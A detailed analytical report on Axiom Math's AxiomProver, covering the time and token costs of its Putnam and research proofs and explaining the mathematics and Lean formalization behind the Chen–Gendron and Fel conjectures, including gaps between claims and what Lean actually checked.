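| B2 | During the exam | 65 | 2 | 417 | 325 | 4,800 |
| B3 | During the exam | 43 | 2.9 | 340 | 422 | 8,500 |
| B4 | Afterwards | 112 | 0.249 | 1,061 | 1,433 | 230 |
| B5 | During the exam | 354 | 18 | 1,495 | 1,967 | 12,000 |
| B6 | Afterwards | 494 | 21 | 1,019 | 1,052 | 20,600 |
| **Median** | | **175** | **7.5** | **990** | **1,080** | **8,400** |

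All twelve problems together took about 45 hours of prover time and 105 million tokens, for just under 12,000 lines of Lean.

A proof that is short on paper can take a lot of work in Lean. Problem A5 is to find which pattern of rises and falls fits the most orderings of the numbers 1 to n. Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver arrived at the same approach, which was to cut each ordering at its largest or smallest number and treat the two pieces separately. People can sketch this argument in a couple of paragraphs, but the Lean proof took 2,054 lines, the most of any problem, because it had to cover every corner case.

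A6 concerns the powers of 2 that divide certain combinations of terms in a sequence, and nearly everyone at the company failed to solve it. One mathematician had the right approach but did not finish. AxiomProver used 16 million tokens to produce a proof of only 588 lines, more than six times as many tokens per line as for A5. It probably spent most of its effort on A6 finding a valid argument, rather than writing one out as it did for A5.

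An open problem can take a lot of computation either because its proof is hard to find or because the proof is long to write in Lean. The parity identity, for example, has a short proof, but nobody had noticed the reformulation that led to it, so the discovery phase could have used far more tokens than the length of the Lean file would suggest.

### What the tokens include

Axiom has not said which tokens it counted. It could have counted the text that the models wrote, including any private reasoning, the text that they read, or both. These counts can differ greatly because an agent usually rereads its history at every turn. For example, an agent that starts with a 50,000-token history and writes 1,000 tokens in each of 100 more turns would write 100,000 tokens but read at least 5 million. Companies that sell access to models generally charge much less per token for reading than for writing,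 so the same total could correspond to very different costs.

The rates in the table suggest that the token count for most problems includes text the system read as well as wrote, or the work of several agents at once, or both. On A4 the system got through about 1,250 tokens per second, which is faster than most language models write. On B4 it got through only 37 per second, which a single model could easily manage. B4 also used few tokens for the length of its proof. It used 249,000 for 1,061 lines, while B2 used eight times as many for a proof less than half as long. Axiom may have counted differently for B4, used a different set-up for it after the exam, or made a mistake in the table.

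Token counts also leave out the computation used to run Lean, which checks each draft on ordinary processors. This computation was probably substantial. Schneidman and colleagues report that Axiom's Lean-checking service, AXLE, had handled millions of internal requests by March 2026. Some of these came from training, so there is no way to tell how many were for a particular proof.

Even an exact token count would not be enough to calculate how much computation a run used, because the sizes of Axiom's models are unknown. A model ten times larger uses roughly ten times as much computation per token.

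### What the minutes include

It is unclear what the minutes Axiom lists measure. The B session lasted three hours, so AxiomProver could not have worked on any B problem for more than 180 minutes before the exam ended. But Axiom lists B1 at 270 minutes and B5 at 354, and marks both as solved in time. Axiom may have added up the time of agents working in parallel, or published figures from a later run.

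Axiom marks B4 as solved after the session, although its 112 minutes would have fitted easily into it. Either the system started late or the figure leaves out earlier failed attempts. The same two explanations apply to A6, which took 259 minutes, because the system had the A problems for more than six hours before the exam ended.

Axiom Math's own accounts of A6 also differ slightly. Its blog post gives a time of five hours and the second-highest token count of the twelve. Its repository gives 259 minutes (about four hours and 20 minutes) and the third-highest count. This is another reason to treat the table as a guide to the order of magnitude.

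### Reports of a day and of a night

Ono gave Axios a figure of roughly 24 hours in May 2026, which is at least about open problems. It is about eight times the Putnam median and nearly three times the longest Putnam run, which seems plausible for research problems.

By then, though, Axiom had posted eight papers and had six more in preparation, so Ono may have been thinking of later work. The Chen–Gendron conjecture does not fit the description, since only part of its proof is in Lean. The figure also doesn't show whether a day was typical or unusually fast, or how much computation was used, which depends on the number of machines.

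According to press accounts, Ono had a proof of the Chen–Gendron conjecture for Dawei Chen by the morning after the two discussed the problem at a conference. Chen and colleagues do not mention in their paper how long AxiomProver took.

If the story is right, it probably describes only the discovery phase, and the separate Lean run could have come days later. The dates give the firmest limit. The conference was in January and the paper appeared in February, so the whole project, including the writing, took less than two months.

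### A rough estimate for one proof

For partially regular primes there is one more useful number, because Chen and colleagues give the length of the Lean file as about 3,500 lines. The Putnam rates then allow a rough estimate. Without B4, whose token count is doubtful, the Putnam proofs took between 0.11 and 0.48 minutes per line and between 4,400 and 27,200 tokens per line. At those rates, 3,500 lines would take:

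- between about 6.5 and 28 hours of prover time;
- between about 16 million and 95 million tokens;
- between about $16 and $2,400, at an assumed price of $1 to $25 per million tokens.

The estimate assumes that the February system worked at the same speed as the December one, that a line of a research proof takes no more effort than a line of an exam solution, and that the Putnam figures include all of the model's work. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. A harder problem would take more time and computation, while two months of improvements to the system could have reduced both. The file's length is also a little misleading, because much of the file proves a classical theorem about Bernoulli numbers that the paper could just cite.

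The dollar range is the least reliable part of the estimate. If Axiom used its own models, it paid for hardware and electricity rather than a listed price per token. The range also excludes the cost of training the models, running Lean and paying the staff.

The range includes Ono's 24 hours, which slightly supports it. But it covers only one successful run, and the authors ran further experiments on the same theorem, so Axiom's total must have been higher than the main run's.

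Failed runs also add to the total time and computation. The best evidence on these is a May 2026 paper on partition polynomials, in which Axiom Math describes giving AxiomProver ten conjectures as separate tasks. The system proved the six whose input files are in the public repository and found a counterexample to part of a seventh.

If all ten tasks had used the same amount of computation, each proof would have taken the equivalent of 1.7 runs. The true figure may be higher, because a successful run can stop as soon as Lean accepts the proof, while a failing run continues until it is stopped. There is no comparable count for February.

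### The scale of later projects

By the autumn Axiom was working on a much larger scale. Its Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, is about 12,000 times as long as the proof about partially regular primes. Axiom reports that dozens of AI agents, working under engineers and mathematicians, wrote the proof's roughly 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

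That is about 1.8 million lines a day, or 1,250 a minute. The Putnam runs produced between four and five lines per minute of prover time, so the later project was nearly 300 times faster by this crude measure. Much of the difference must come from running more agents at once, and the models had probably improved too.

The task was also different, because AxiomProver had to find its own proofs in February, whereas the agents in the later project started from a published proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint that the agents received at the start and lists 715 papers and books and 31 contributors. The team still had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, including a problem in the proof of one important theorem, so the agents could not just copy the literature.

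Nine days after that release, the company published a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a roughly 7,500-page online reference work on algebraic geometry. The Lean version has about 16 million lines, according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, or about 2,100 per page of the original. The classification took about 2,900 lines per page. At either rate, a four-page proof like those in the February papers would take roughly 10,000 lines, about three times the length of the file on partially regular primes.

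## The Chen–Gendron conjecture: a proof found first and formalized in part

The Chen–Gendron conjecture is the only one of the four February results whose proof is not fully formalized in Lean. The Lean file proves just one identity, and the rest of the proof is short enough to check by hand.

### Why geometers needed the formula

A Riemann surface is a surface, such as a sphere or the surface of a doughnut, on which one can do calculus with complex numbers. A k-differential on it is an expression that looks like f(z)(dz)ᵏ near each point. It has zeros and poles, and it makes the surface flat except at some cone-shaped points. Geometers want to know when they can deform one k-differential continuously into another without changing the orders of its zeros and poles.

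Spin parity is either even or odd and stays the same under any such deformation, so two k-differentials with different parities belong to separate families. For k ≥ 3 the classification of these families is still largely unknown, and spin parity is one of the few tools available.

For odd k the parity is hard to compute, even when the surface is simple, because its definition uses a second surface that covers the original one k times and can be far more complicated. For example, if k = 11 and the 11-differential on a sphere has zeros of order 2 and 6 and a pole of order 30, the cover has five holes.

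In the appendix to their paper, Chen and Gendron found a way around this for spheres with three zeros or poles. In the main case, they showed that the parity is the same as the parity of a count of whole numbers, which involves no geometry. They then extended the answer to spheres with more zeros and poles, and to surfaces of genus one, by adding the points one at a time. They labelled these theorems conditional because they couldn't prove what the parity of the count was.

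The count, Nₖ(n), depends on an odd number k ≥ 3 and a whole number n. It is the number of pairs (b₁, b₂) that meet three conditions:

- b₁ and b₂ are both between 1 and (k − 1)/2.
- b₁ + b₂ is at least (k + 1)/2.
- b₂ leaves the same remainder as n·b₁ on division by k.

The conjecture is that if neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k, then Nₖ(n) and (k + 1)/4, rounded down, are either both even or both odd. Surprisingly, the predicted parity doesn't depend on n. For k = 19, for example, Chen and Gendron list counts of 1, 3 and 5 for different values of n, but no even counts.

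Chen and Gendron checked the cases up to k = 21 and proved the case n = 1, where Nₖ(1) is the number of whole numbers from (k + 1)/4 to (k − 1)/2. Dawei Chen also discussed the conjecture with the mathematician Dubi Kelmer. It stayed open for five years, but this is only weak evidence that it was hard, because it was in the appendix to a long geometry paper, where few number theorists were likely to see it.

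### Two phases of work

According to press accounts, Dawei Chen had already tried ChatGPT without success before bringing the conjecture to Ono at the January conference.

In the discovery phase, AxiomProver worked from the conjecture alone. According to Chen and colleagues, it restated the conjecture using Jacobi symbols (explained below) and reduced the problem to an identity about a sum of rounded-down fractions. They call this reduction the "key elusive step". They credit AxiomProver with the proof but have not published its output from this phase, so it is unclear whether the system wrote out the remaining steps in full or only named the classical results to use.

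In the formalization phase, the problem was only this identity, which is Lemma 2.5 in the paper. People therefore decided how much of the argument to formalize in Lean.

### From the count to a sum

Write m for (k − 1)/2. The proof introduces a new quantity, Fₖ(a), defined for any whole number a as the sum

Fₖ(a) = ⌊(a + m)/k⌋ + ⌊(2a + m)/k⌋ + … + ⌊(ma + m)/k⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Lemma 2.5 is the identity

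Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n).

The two sums can be compared term by term. For each b from 1 to m, let r be the remainder when nb is divided by k. Going from n to n + 1 adds b to the numerator of the b-th term, which raises its rounded-down value by 0 or 1. The increase is 1 exactly when r is at most m and b + r is at least m + 1. These are also the conditions for Nₖ(n) to include the pair (b, r), which is the only pair starting with b that it can include. Summing over all b gives the identity.

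The sphere described above leads to k = 11 and n = 3, so m is 5:

| b | Remainder of 3b | Does the pair count? | Term of F₁₁(4) | Term of F₁₁(3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | No, 1 + 3 is less than 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | No, 6 is more than 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | No, 9 is more than 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | No, 4 + 1 is less than 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
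| **Total** | | **N₁₁(3) = 1** | **5** | **4** | **1** |

The conjecture predicts the parity of 12/4 = 3, which is odd, and the count is indeed odd.

### The parity of the sum

The identity reduces a question about pairs to whether Fₖ(a) is even or odd, which can be determined with Jacobi symbols. For an odd prime k that does not divide a, the symbol (a/k) is +1 if a and some square number leave the same remainder when divided by k, and −1 otherwise. For a composite odd k, the symbol is the product of the symbols for k's prime factors.

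For each i from 1 to m, dividing ai by k gives a quotient and a remainder. The i-th term of Fₖ(a) is the quotient, plus 1 if the remainder is larger than m. Fₖ(a) is therefore S + L, where S is the sum of the quotients and L is the number of remainders larger than m.

Two nineteenth-century results connect S and L to the same symbol, provided that a and k share no factor. Eisenstein's lemma, which needs a to be odd, gives (a/k) = +1 exactly when S is even. The Gauss–Schering lemma gives (a/k) = +1 exactly when L is even, whether a is odd or even. Chen and colleagues combine them as follows:

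1. If a is odd, S and L are both even or both odd, so Fₖ(a) is even.
2. If a is even, Eisenstein's lemma does not apply to a, but it does apply to a + k, which is odd and has the same symbol. Replacing a with a + k adds 1 + 2 + … + m to S. This total equals (k² − 1)/8, so Fₖ(a) has the parity of (k² − 1)/8.
3. The numbers (k² − 1)/8 and ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ always have the same parity. Both are even if k leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, and odd if it leaves 3 or 5.
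4. One of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even. One of the two sums in the identity is therefore even, and the other has the parity that the conjecture predicts. So does their difference, Nₖ(n).

In the example, F₁₁(3) = 4 is even and F₁₁(4) = 5 is odd, as these steps require. The symbol (2/k) follows the same pattern as step 3, since it is +1 for remainders 1 and 7 and −1 for remainders 3 and 5. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the simpler statement that Nₖ(n) is even exactly when (2/k) = +1.

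With the conjecture proved, Chen and Gendron's theorems no longer depend on an unproved assumption. The symbols also simplify the formula for the spin parity of a k-differential on a sphere. If its zeros and poles have orders 2m₁, 2m₂ and so on, let dᵢ be the greatest common divisor of mᵢ and k. The spin parity is the parity of the number of zeros and poles for which (2/dᵢ) differs from (2/k). In the example every dᵢ is 1, so every (2/dᵢ) is +1, while (2/11) is −1. All three points therefore count, which makes the spin parity odd.

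### A proof without Jacobi symbols

Jacobi symbols seem to have led AxiomProver to the proof, but the proof does not need them. It depends on how the parities of S and L are related, and a common textbook proof of Eisenstein's lemma already contains an argument for that. Let T be 1 + 2 + … + m, and suppose again that a and k share no factor.

1. The numbers a, 2a, …, ma add up to aT. They also add up to kS plus the sum of their remainders on division by k.
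2. Replace each remainder r that is larger than m with k − r. The new list consists of the numbers from 1 to m in some order, so it adds up to T.
3. Since k is odd, each replacement changes an even number to an odd one or the reverse. There are L replacements, so the sum of the original remainders has the parity of T + L.
4. It follows that aT has the parity of S + T + L, and so Fₖ(a) = S + L has the parity of (a − 1)T.
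5. By the identity, Nₖ(n) has the parity of nT − (n − 1)T = T, which is (k² − 1)/8.

This version covers odd and even a together and uses only remainders. It makes the part of the proof outside Lean easy to check, and formalizing that part would probably not have taken much work.

### What the Lean theorem states

The formal statement consists of two definitions and a theorem. The table below lists them in order, omitting only a duplicate definition of m and the lines that introduce names. It uses the hypothesis names from solution.lean, AxiomProver's proof file.

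| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `let m := (k - 1) / 2` | m is half of k − 1. |
| `Finset.card (Finset.filter (fun p : ℕ × ℕ =>` | Count the pairs p of natural numbers that satisfy the next two conditions. |
| `m + 1 ≤ p.1 + p.2 ∧` | The two numbers add up to at least m + 1, and |
| `p.2 % k = (n * p.1) % k)` | the second number leaves the same remainder as n times the first. |
| `(Finset.Icc 1 m ×ˢ Finset.Icc 1 m))` | Both numbers are between 1 and m. |
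| `∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 m, (a * i + m) / k` | This is Fₖ(a), a sum over i from 1 to m. |
| `(hk_ge : 3 ≤ k) (hk_odd : Odd k)` | Assume that k is odd and at least 3. |
| `(_hn_coprime : Nat.Coprime n k)` | Assume that n and k share no factor. |
| `(_hn1_coprime : Nat.Coprime (n + 1) k)` | Assume that n + 1 and k share no factor. |
| `(countingFunctionN k n : ℤ) =` | Then Nₖ(n) equals |
| `(floorSumF k (n + 1) : ℤ) - (floorSumF k n : ℤ)` | Fₖ(n + 1) minus Fₖ(n). |

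The line for Fₖ(a) has no symbol for rounding down because Lean already rounds down when it divides one natural number by another. For instance, 17 / 11 is 1 in Lean, as the definition of Fₖ(a) requires.

The symbol ℤ makes Lean treat the three quantities in the equation as integers, so the subtraction is ordinary and can give a negative result. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. With natural numbers, the equation could hold with Nₖ(n) = 0 even if Fₖ(n + 1) were smaller than Fₖ(n).

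The underscores at the start of `_hn_coprime` and `_hn1_coprime` mark the two assumptions that the identity turned out not to need. Chen and colleagues credit AxiomProver with recognizing this. This is a modest achievement, since Lean itself warns about unused assumptions.

The Lean theorem also restricts n to natural numbers, while the original conjecture allows any integer. The difference is minor, because adding a multiple of k to n doesn't change Nₖ(n), so one can always replace a negative n with a positive one.

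The proof file, solution.lean, is only 149 lines long, according to wal.sh's *Lean 4.26.0 on FreeBSD 15.0-RELEASE*, a programmer's account on a personal website of building the files in February. Its intermediate lemmas largely follow the proof in the paper. One turns a difference between rounded-down terms into a 0 or a 1, and others rewrite the count and the difference of the two sums as sums over i. wal.sh's *AxiomProver* (2026) shows that a single command then proves the main theorem by using three of these lemmas to rewrite the equation until both sides are the same.

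### What is not in Lean

The theorem contains neither `⌊(k + 1)/4⌋` nor any statement that Nₖ(n) is even or odd. The Lean proof therefore establishes that Nₖ(n) is a difference of two sums, but doesn't prove the conjecture. The argument for the parity of Fₖ(a) (Lemma 2.4 in the paper), the final step that combines it with the identity, and all the geometry are in ordinary mathematics only.

The identity alone can't establish the parity, as a small case shows. Let k be 3 and n be 2. The conjecture doesn't apply here, because n + 1 shares a factor with k. The identity still holds, with both sides equal to 0, but the predicted parity is that of ⌊4/4⌋ = 1, which is odd, so the prediction fails. The conjecture therefore needs its assumption about common factors, and the proof uses that assumption only in the part that Lean has not checked.

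Chen and colleagues stopped at the identity to avoid the extra work of formalizing Eisenstein's lemma and the Gauss–Schering lemma, on which Lemma 2.4 depends. Mathlib's *Lemmas of Gauss and Eisenstein* covers these results only for prime k, whereas the conjecture is about every odd k. Mathlib's *The Jacobi Symbol* covers composite k and includes the value of (2/k), but it lists neither lemma.

This explanation is reasonable for a quick experiment, but the gap looks fairly easy to fill. Mathlib already has the rearrangement of remainders used in step 2 of the proof that avoids Jacobi symbols, again for primes. The same argument works for any odd k that shares no factor with a.

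The researchers could also have had AxiomProver assume the two classical lemmas and prove everything else in the number theory. Lean would then have checked the whole deduction from those lemmas to the conjecture. Axiom has since used this approach in other work, including a Lean proof from September 2026 that it describes as "conditional on two stated literature inputs".

### The February and July versions

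In the February abstract, Chen and colleagues described the proof as a reduction to a combinatorial identity and standard facts about Jacobi symbols. A careful reader could work out that only the identity had been formalized in Lean, but this was easy to miss. The programmer behind wal.sh compiled the files and reproduced the formal statement correctly, but summarized the method behind the paper's main result as "Formalized in Lean 4.26.0 with Mathlib". The site's overview of the four problems also describes all the proofs as verified in Lean.

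The July 2026 revision is much clearer. Chen and colleagues now emphasize in the abstract that AxiomProver formalized the identity "and not the geometric results on k-differentials". They also print the Lean statement in the appendix, explain its notation for readers who don't know Lean, and report a check of the file with AXLE.

Even so, the new wording slightly misdescribes which part of the proof was formalized. The abstract contrasts the identity with the geometry, which could suggest that all the number theory is in Lean. The appendix goes further, calling the identity "equivalently, the number-theoretic content" of the conjecture. Later, it states more accurately that Lemma 2.4 was not formalized.

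## Fel's conjecture: a proof formalized from statement to end

Lean checked the whole proof of Fel's conjecture, from the definitions to the final formula. The conjecture connects two ways of describing a set of coins, by the amounts they can't make and by the cases where different combinations of them add up to the same amount.

### Gaps, Hilbert series and syzygies

A numerical semigroup is a set of whole numbers that contains 0, contains the sum of any two of its members and leaves out only finitely many whole numbers. Its generators d₁, …, dₘ are the coins. They can't all share a factor greater than 1, because coins of 4 and 6, for example, would leave out every odd amount.

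Coins of 3 and 5 give the semigroup ⟨3, 5⟩, with gaps 1, 2, 4 and 7. Fel's formula uses the power sums Gᵣ, where Gᵣ is the sum of the r-th powers of the gaps. Here G₀ = 4, the number of gaps, and G₁ = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14.

The Hilbert series lists the payable amounts as exponents. For ⟨3, 5⟩ it begins 1 + z³ + z⁵ + z⁶ + z⁸, and it is equal to the fraction

H(z) = (1 − z¹⁵) / ((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)).

The denominator has one factor for each coin. By itself, 1/((1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)) would count every way of paying each amount, so it would count 15 twice, once as five 3s and once as three 5s. The numerator, 1 − z¹⁵, removes the duplicates.

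Coins of 4, 5 and 6 have two basic coincidences, 5 + 5 = 4 + 6 and 6 + 6 = 4 + 4 + 4. The corrections at 10 and 12 overlap at 22, so the numerator is 1 − z¹⁰ − z¹² + z²². Algebraists call the two coincidences relations, or first syzygies, of degrees 10 and 12, and the relation between them a second syzygy, of degree 22.

Fel combines these degrees in alternating sums. Cₙ is the sum of the n-th powers of the first syzygy degrees, minus the same sum for the second syzygies, and so on. For ⟨4, 5, 6⟩ it is 10ⁿ + 12ⁿ − 22ⁿ, and for ⟨3, 5⟩ it is just 15ⁿ. The coefficient Kₚ in the conjecture is Cₘ₊ₚ divided by (−1)ᵐ · d₁d₂⋯dₘ · (m + p)!/p!. For ⟨3, 5⟩ the divisor is 15(p + 1)(p + 2), which gives

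Kₚ = 15ᵖ⁺¹ / ((p + 1)(p + 2)).

### The polynomials Tₙ and the conjecture

The formula also uses a family of polynomials T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. If x is a random point between 0 and 3 and y is a random point between 0 and 5, then Tₙ is the average value of (x + y)ⁿ. The average of x + y is 4, so T₁ = 4.

In *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies*, Fel (2020) obtains the same polynomials by dividing alternating sums, such as 3ⁿ + 5ⁿ − 8ⁿ, by a known factor. For n = 3, the sum is −360 and the factor is −90, which again gives T₁ = 4.

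Each Tₙ can be written in terms of the power sums of the coins, σₖ = d₁ᵏ + … + dₘᵏ, using the same expression for every semigroup:

- T₀ = 1
- T₁(σ) = σ₁/2
- T₂(σ) = (3σ₁² + σ₂)/12
- T₃(σ) = σ₁(σ₁² + σ₂)/8

Fel also uses these expressions with different numbers in place of the σₖ, namely δₖ = (σₖ − 1)/2ᵏ. The conjecture is that for every numerical semigroup and every p ≥ 0,

Kₚ = Σ (p choose r) · Tₚ₋ᵣ(σ) · Gᵣ + 2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) · Tₚ₊₁(δ),

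where the sum runs over r from 0 to p. The left side comes from the syzygies, while the right side uses only the gaps and the coins.

For ⟨3, 5⟩, σ₁ = 8, σ₂ = 34, δ₁ = 3.5 and δ₂ = 8.25. The first two cases are:

- K₀ = G₀ + 2 · T₁(δ) = 4 + 3.5 = 7.5
- K₁ = G₁ + T₁(σ) · G₀ + 2 · T₂(δ) = 14 + 16 + 7.5 = 37.5

They agree with 15/2 and 225/6. The table continues the calculation to p = 3.

| p | Gₚ | Tₚ(σ) | Last term of the formula | Kₚ |
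|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 14 | 4 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 18.83 | 23.92 | 281.25 |
| 3 | 416 | 98 | 92.25 | 2,531.25 |

Fel found the formula by spotting a pattern. He worked out K₀ to K₃ by repeated substitution and used Mathematica for K₄, K₅ and K₆. He reported "enormous technical difficulties" beyond K₆, but the coefficients he already had looked like the Tₙ. He also pointed out that the general formula would make every Kₚ positive, which is not obvious from an alternating sum.

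In *Quasimodular forms arising from Jacobi's theta function and special symmetric polynomials* (2025), Amdeberhan, Fel and Ono later connected the Tₙ with power series from Ramanujan's "Lost Notebook". According to Axiom, that paper also settled some earlier conjectures about the Tₙ.

### Replacing z with eᵗ

Fel's calculations became unmanageable partly because he extracted the power sums by differentiating the numerator repeatedly and setting z = 1. Differentiating z¹⁵ three times in this way gives 15 · 14 · 13, not 15³, so he had to convert these products into powers using coefficients called Stirling numbers. The conversion gets longer with each derivative.

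The February paper avoids this by replacing z with eᵗ. The term z¹⁵ becomes e¹⁵ᵗ, and the coefficient of tⁿ in its expansion is 15ⁿ/n!, so the powers appear directly. A series whose coefficients are a sequence of numbers divided by n! is called an exponential generating function. The proof turns each quantity in the conjecture into such a series:

1. Let Φ(z) be the sum of zᵍ over the gaps g. Every whole number is either payable or a gap, so H(z) + Φ(z) = 1/(1 − z). Let P(z) be the denominator of H(z) and Q(z) its numerator. Multiplying by P(z) and rearranging gives Q(z) = P(z)/(1 − z) − P(z)Φ(z).
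2. Replace z with eᵗ. The coefficient of tⁿ in Φ(eᵗ) is Gₙ/n!, and for n ≥ 1 the coefficient of tⁿ in 1 − Q(eᵗ) is Cₙ/n!.
3. P(eᵗ) is (−1)ᵐ · d₁⋯dₘ · tᵐ · A(t), where the coefficient of tⁿ in A(t) is Tₙ(σ)/n!.
4. Dividing P(eᵗ) by 1 − eᵗ gives (−1)ᵐ⁺¹ · d₁⋯dₘ · tᵐ⁻¹ · B(t), where the coefficient of tⁿ in B(t) is 2ⁿTₙ(δ)/n!.
5. Compare the coefficients of tᵐ⁺ᵖ on the two sides. The product of A(t) and Φ(eᵗ) gives the sum in Fel's formula, and B(t) gives the last term.

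For ⟨3, 5⟩ and p = 1, the left side in step 5 is the coefficient of t³ in e¹⁵ᵗ, which is 15³/6 = 562.5. On the right, A(t) begins 1 + 4t and Φ(eᵗ) begins 4 + 14t, so the coefficient of t in their product is 14 + 16 = 30. Adding the coefficient of t² in B(t), which is 7.5, gives 37.5. Multiplying this by 15, the product of the coins, gives 562.5, the same as the left side.

The multiplication in step 1 must come before the substitution z = eᵗ. Substituting directly into the Hilbert series would give an infinite sum that becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + … at t = 0 and diverges. After the multiplication, all the terms are polynomials, so the substitution is valid.

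Step 4 shows where δₖ comes from. A(t) is a product with one factor, (eᵈᵗ − 1)/(dt), for each coin d. Its logarithm is a sum in which each coin d contributes c₁dt + c₂d²t² + …, with the same constants for every coin, so the total is c₁σ₁t + c₂σ₂t² + …. B(t) is A(t) divided by (eᵗ − 1)/t, the factor that a coin of value 1 would have, so its logarithm has σₖ − 1 in place of each σₖ. Fel writes σₖ − 1 as 2ᵏδₖ. The powers of 2 in the conjecture only cancel those in the definition of δₖ.

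The constants cₖ are Bernoulli numbers divided by k · k!. The first two are 1/2 and 1/24.

The same equation gives some of Fel's older results. On the right side, every power of t from t¹ to tᵐ⁻² has coefficient zero, so the alternating sums C₁ to Cₘ₋₂ must be zero. For ⟨4, 5, 6⟩, this means 10 + 12 − 22 = 0. Kumar and Martino (2011) had already proved Fel's earlier identities algebraically in *An Algebraic Proof for the Identities for Degree of Syzygies in Numerical Semigroup*.

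The proof never uses the fact that the sum of two payable amounts is payable. It works for any finite set of whole numbers in place of the gaps, and any positive whole numbers in place of the coins. For example, take the coins 3 and 5 but suppose there are no gaps. The formula then gives K₀ = 0 + 3.5. Here Q(z) = (1 − z³)(1 − z⁵)/(1 − z), so C₂ = 25 + 36 + 49 − 1 − 4 = 105, and 105/30 is also 3.5. Fel's conjecture is therefore a special case of a general identity between polynomials. The semigroup is needed only to interpret Kₚ in terms of syzygies.

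This makes the proof easier than the conjecture's terminology suggests, and helps explain why Mathlib had enough material for the proof. It still required finding the right change of variable, which Fel's paper does not use.

### What is known about the Lean proof

According to Axiom's blog post, the formal statement uses Mathlib's theory of formal power series, and the lemmas in the proof are about expanding series, multiplying them and extracting coefficients. The paper's argument, which was reconstructed from the Lean code, uses the same techniques, although the authors may have reordered or shortened it for readers.

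The blog post is also more specific than the paper about human help. Axiom's staff gave no hints, wrote no helper lemmas and did not repair the Lean proof by hand after the run started. AxiomProver must have written the Lean definitions itself, because the only mathematics among the listed input files is in TeX. Axiom writes that the system began with "a small package of formal definitions", which could be misread as definitions in Lean.

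Lean users gave some independent evidence about the proof two days after Axiom's announcement. In *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, a forum thread that Anh Nguyễn began in February 2026, Adam Topaz and Bryan Wang worked out how little of Mathlib the proof file needs. They got it down to four imports:

- `Mathlib.NumberTheory.Bernoulli`, on Bernoulli numbers and their generating functions.
- `Mathlib.Analysis.Normed.Module.Basic`, a basic file from analysis.
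- `Mathlib.Data.Int.Order.Units`, on the integers 1 and −1.
- `Mathlib.Tactic.IntervalCases`, a tactic that splits a proof into cases when a number can take only a few values.

The first import is consistent with a proof like the one in the paper, which uses Bernoulli numbers to link the Tₙ to the power sums. None of the four imports is about the free resolutions that define syzygies. This evidence is indirect, because each import brings in many other files and a proof could use Bernoulli numbers in more than one way.

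Topaz had first tested code from a different AxiomProver paper's repository, and the thread still contains import lists from that code, which look much more elementary and are unrelated to Fel's conjecture. After finding the right file, he called the proof "pretty impressive to have been done by AI". Others in the thread questioned how important the conjecture was.

Neither the paper nor the repository's readme gives the length of the proof. Reservoir's *FelConjecture* (2026), an entry in Lean's package index, shows that the repository's updated version dates from 11 September 2026 and compiles.

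### Does the formal statement match the conjecture?

The February paper defines Kₚ from the Hilbert numerator and so avoids the minimal free resolution. That resolution is a chain of algebraic objects that records the relations between the generators, then the relations between those relations, and so on.

This loses no information that the conjecture needs. The numerator doesn't always show every syzygy, because a first syzygy and a second syzygy of the same degree cancel. But they also cancel in Cₙ, where the n-th powers of their degrees have opposite signs. The numerator therefore always gives the right Cₙ and Kₚ.

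Fel starts from a standard theorem of commutative algebra that links the numerator to the syzygies. The formal proof doesn't depend on that theorem, but anyone who computes the degrees from a minimal free resolution and then applies the formula relies on both the theorem and AxiomProver's proof.

The paper does not print the Lean statement, so readers have to check it in problem.lean. They should look for four things in particular:

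- **The definition of Kₚ.** It has to come from the Hilbert numerator. If the file defined Kₚ by the right side of Fel's formula, the theorem would be true but empty.
- **The type of number.** K₀ is 7.5 for ⟨3, 5⟩, so the formula needs fractions. With natural numbers, Lean would round 2ᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1) down.
- **The polynomials Tₙ.** They have to be defined in terms of power sums, because the formula also applies them to the δₖ. For ⟨3, 5⟩, δₖ is (3/2)ᵏ + (5/2)ᵏ − (1/2)ᵏ, and the minus sign means that it is not an ordinary sum of k-th powers.
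- **The assumptions.** The theorem has to cover any number of generators and every p ≥ 0.

A missing assumption would be less worrying here than an extra one. For example, the statement does not have to require that every coin is necessary, and a theorem without that condition would be slightly stronger than the conjecture. Adding a redundant coin of 8 to ⟨3, 5⟩ changes the numerator and changes K₀ to 11.5, but the formula still gives the right answer.

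The repository also includes a set-up for Comparator, which tests whether the proof file proves the statement in problem.lean.

### A probable misprint in the paper

The February paper writes out the first few Kₚ as explicit formulas, and the one for K₃ appears to contain a misprint. According to the general formula, the term with G₁ should be

3 · T₂(σ) · G₁ = (3σ₁² + σ₂)/4 · G₁.

Fel's 2020 paper divides this term by 4, whereas the new paper appears to divide it by 12. For ⟨3, 5⟩, dividing by 12 would reduce the term from 791 to about 264, and K₃ from 2,531.25 to about 2,004. The correct value of K₃ is 15⁴/20 = 2,531.25. The 12 may have come from the formula for K₂, where the same expression, 3σ₁² + σ₂, is correctly divided by 12.

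The last line of the derivation of the generating function for 1 − Q(eᵗ) has a smaller mistake, Cᵣ instead of Cₙ. Neither mistake affects the theorem or the rest of the proof.

Lean could not have caught either of them, because it checked solution.lean and people wrote the paper afterwards. The script Chen and colleagues used to verify the worked examples can find errors only in the formulas it evaluates. Anyone using one of the explicit formulas should test it on ⟨3, 5⟩ first.

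## Partially regular primes and dead ends: a new estimate and a rediscovered theorem

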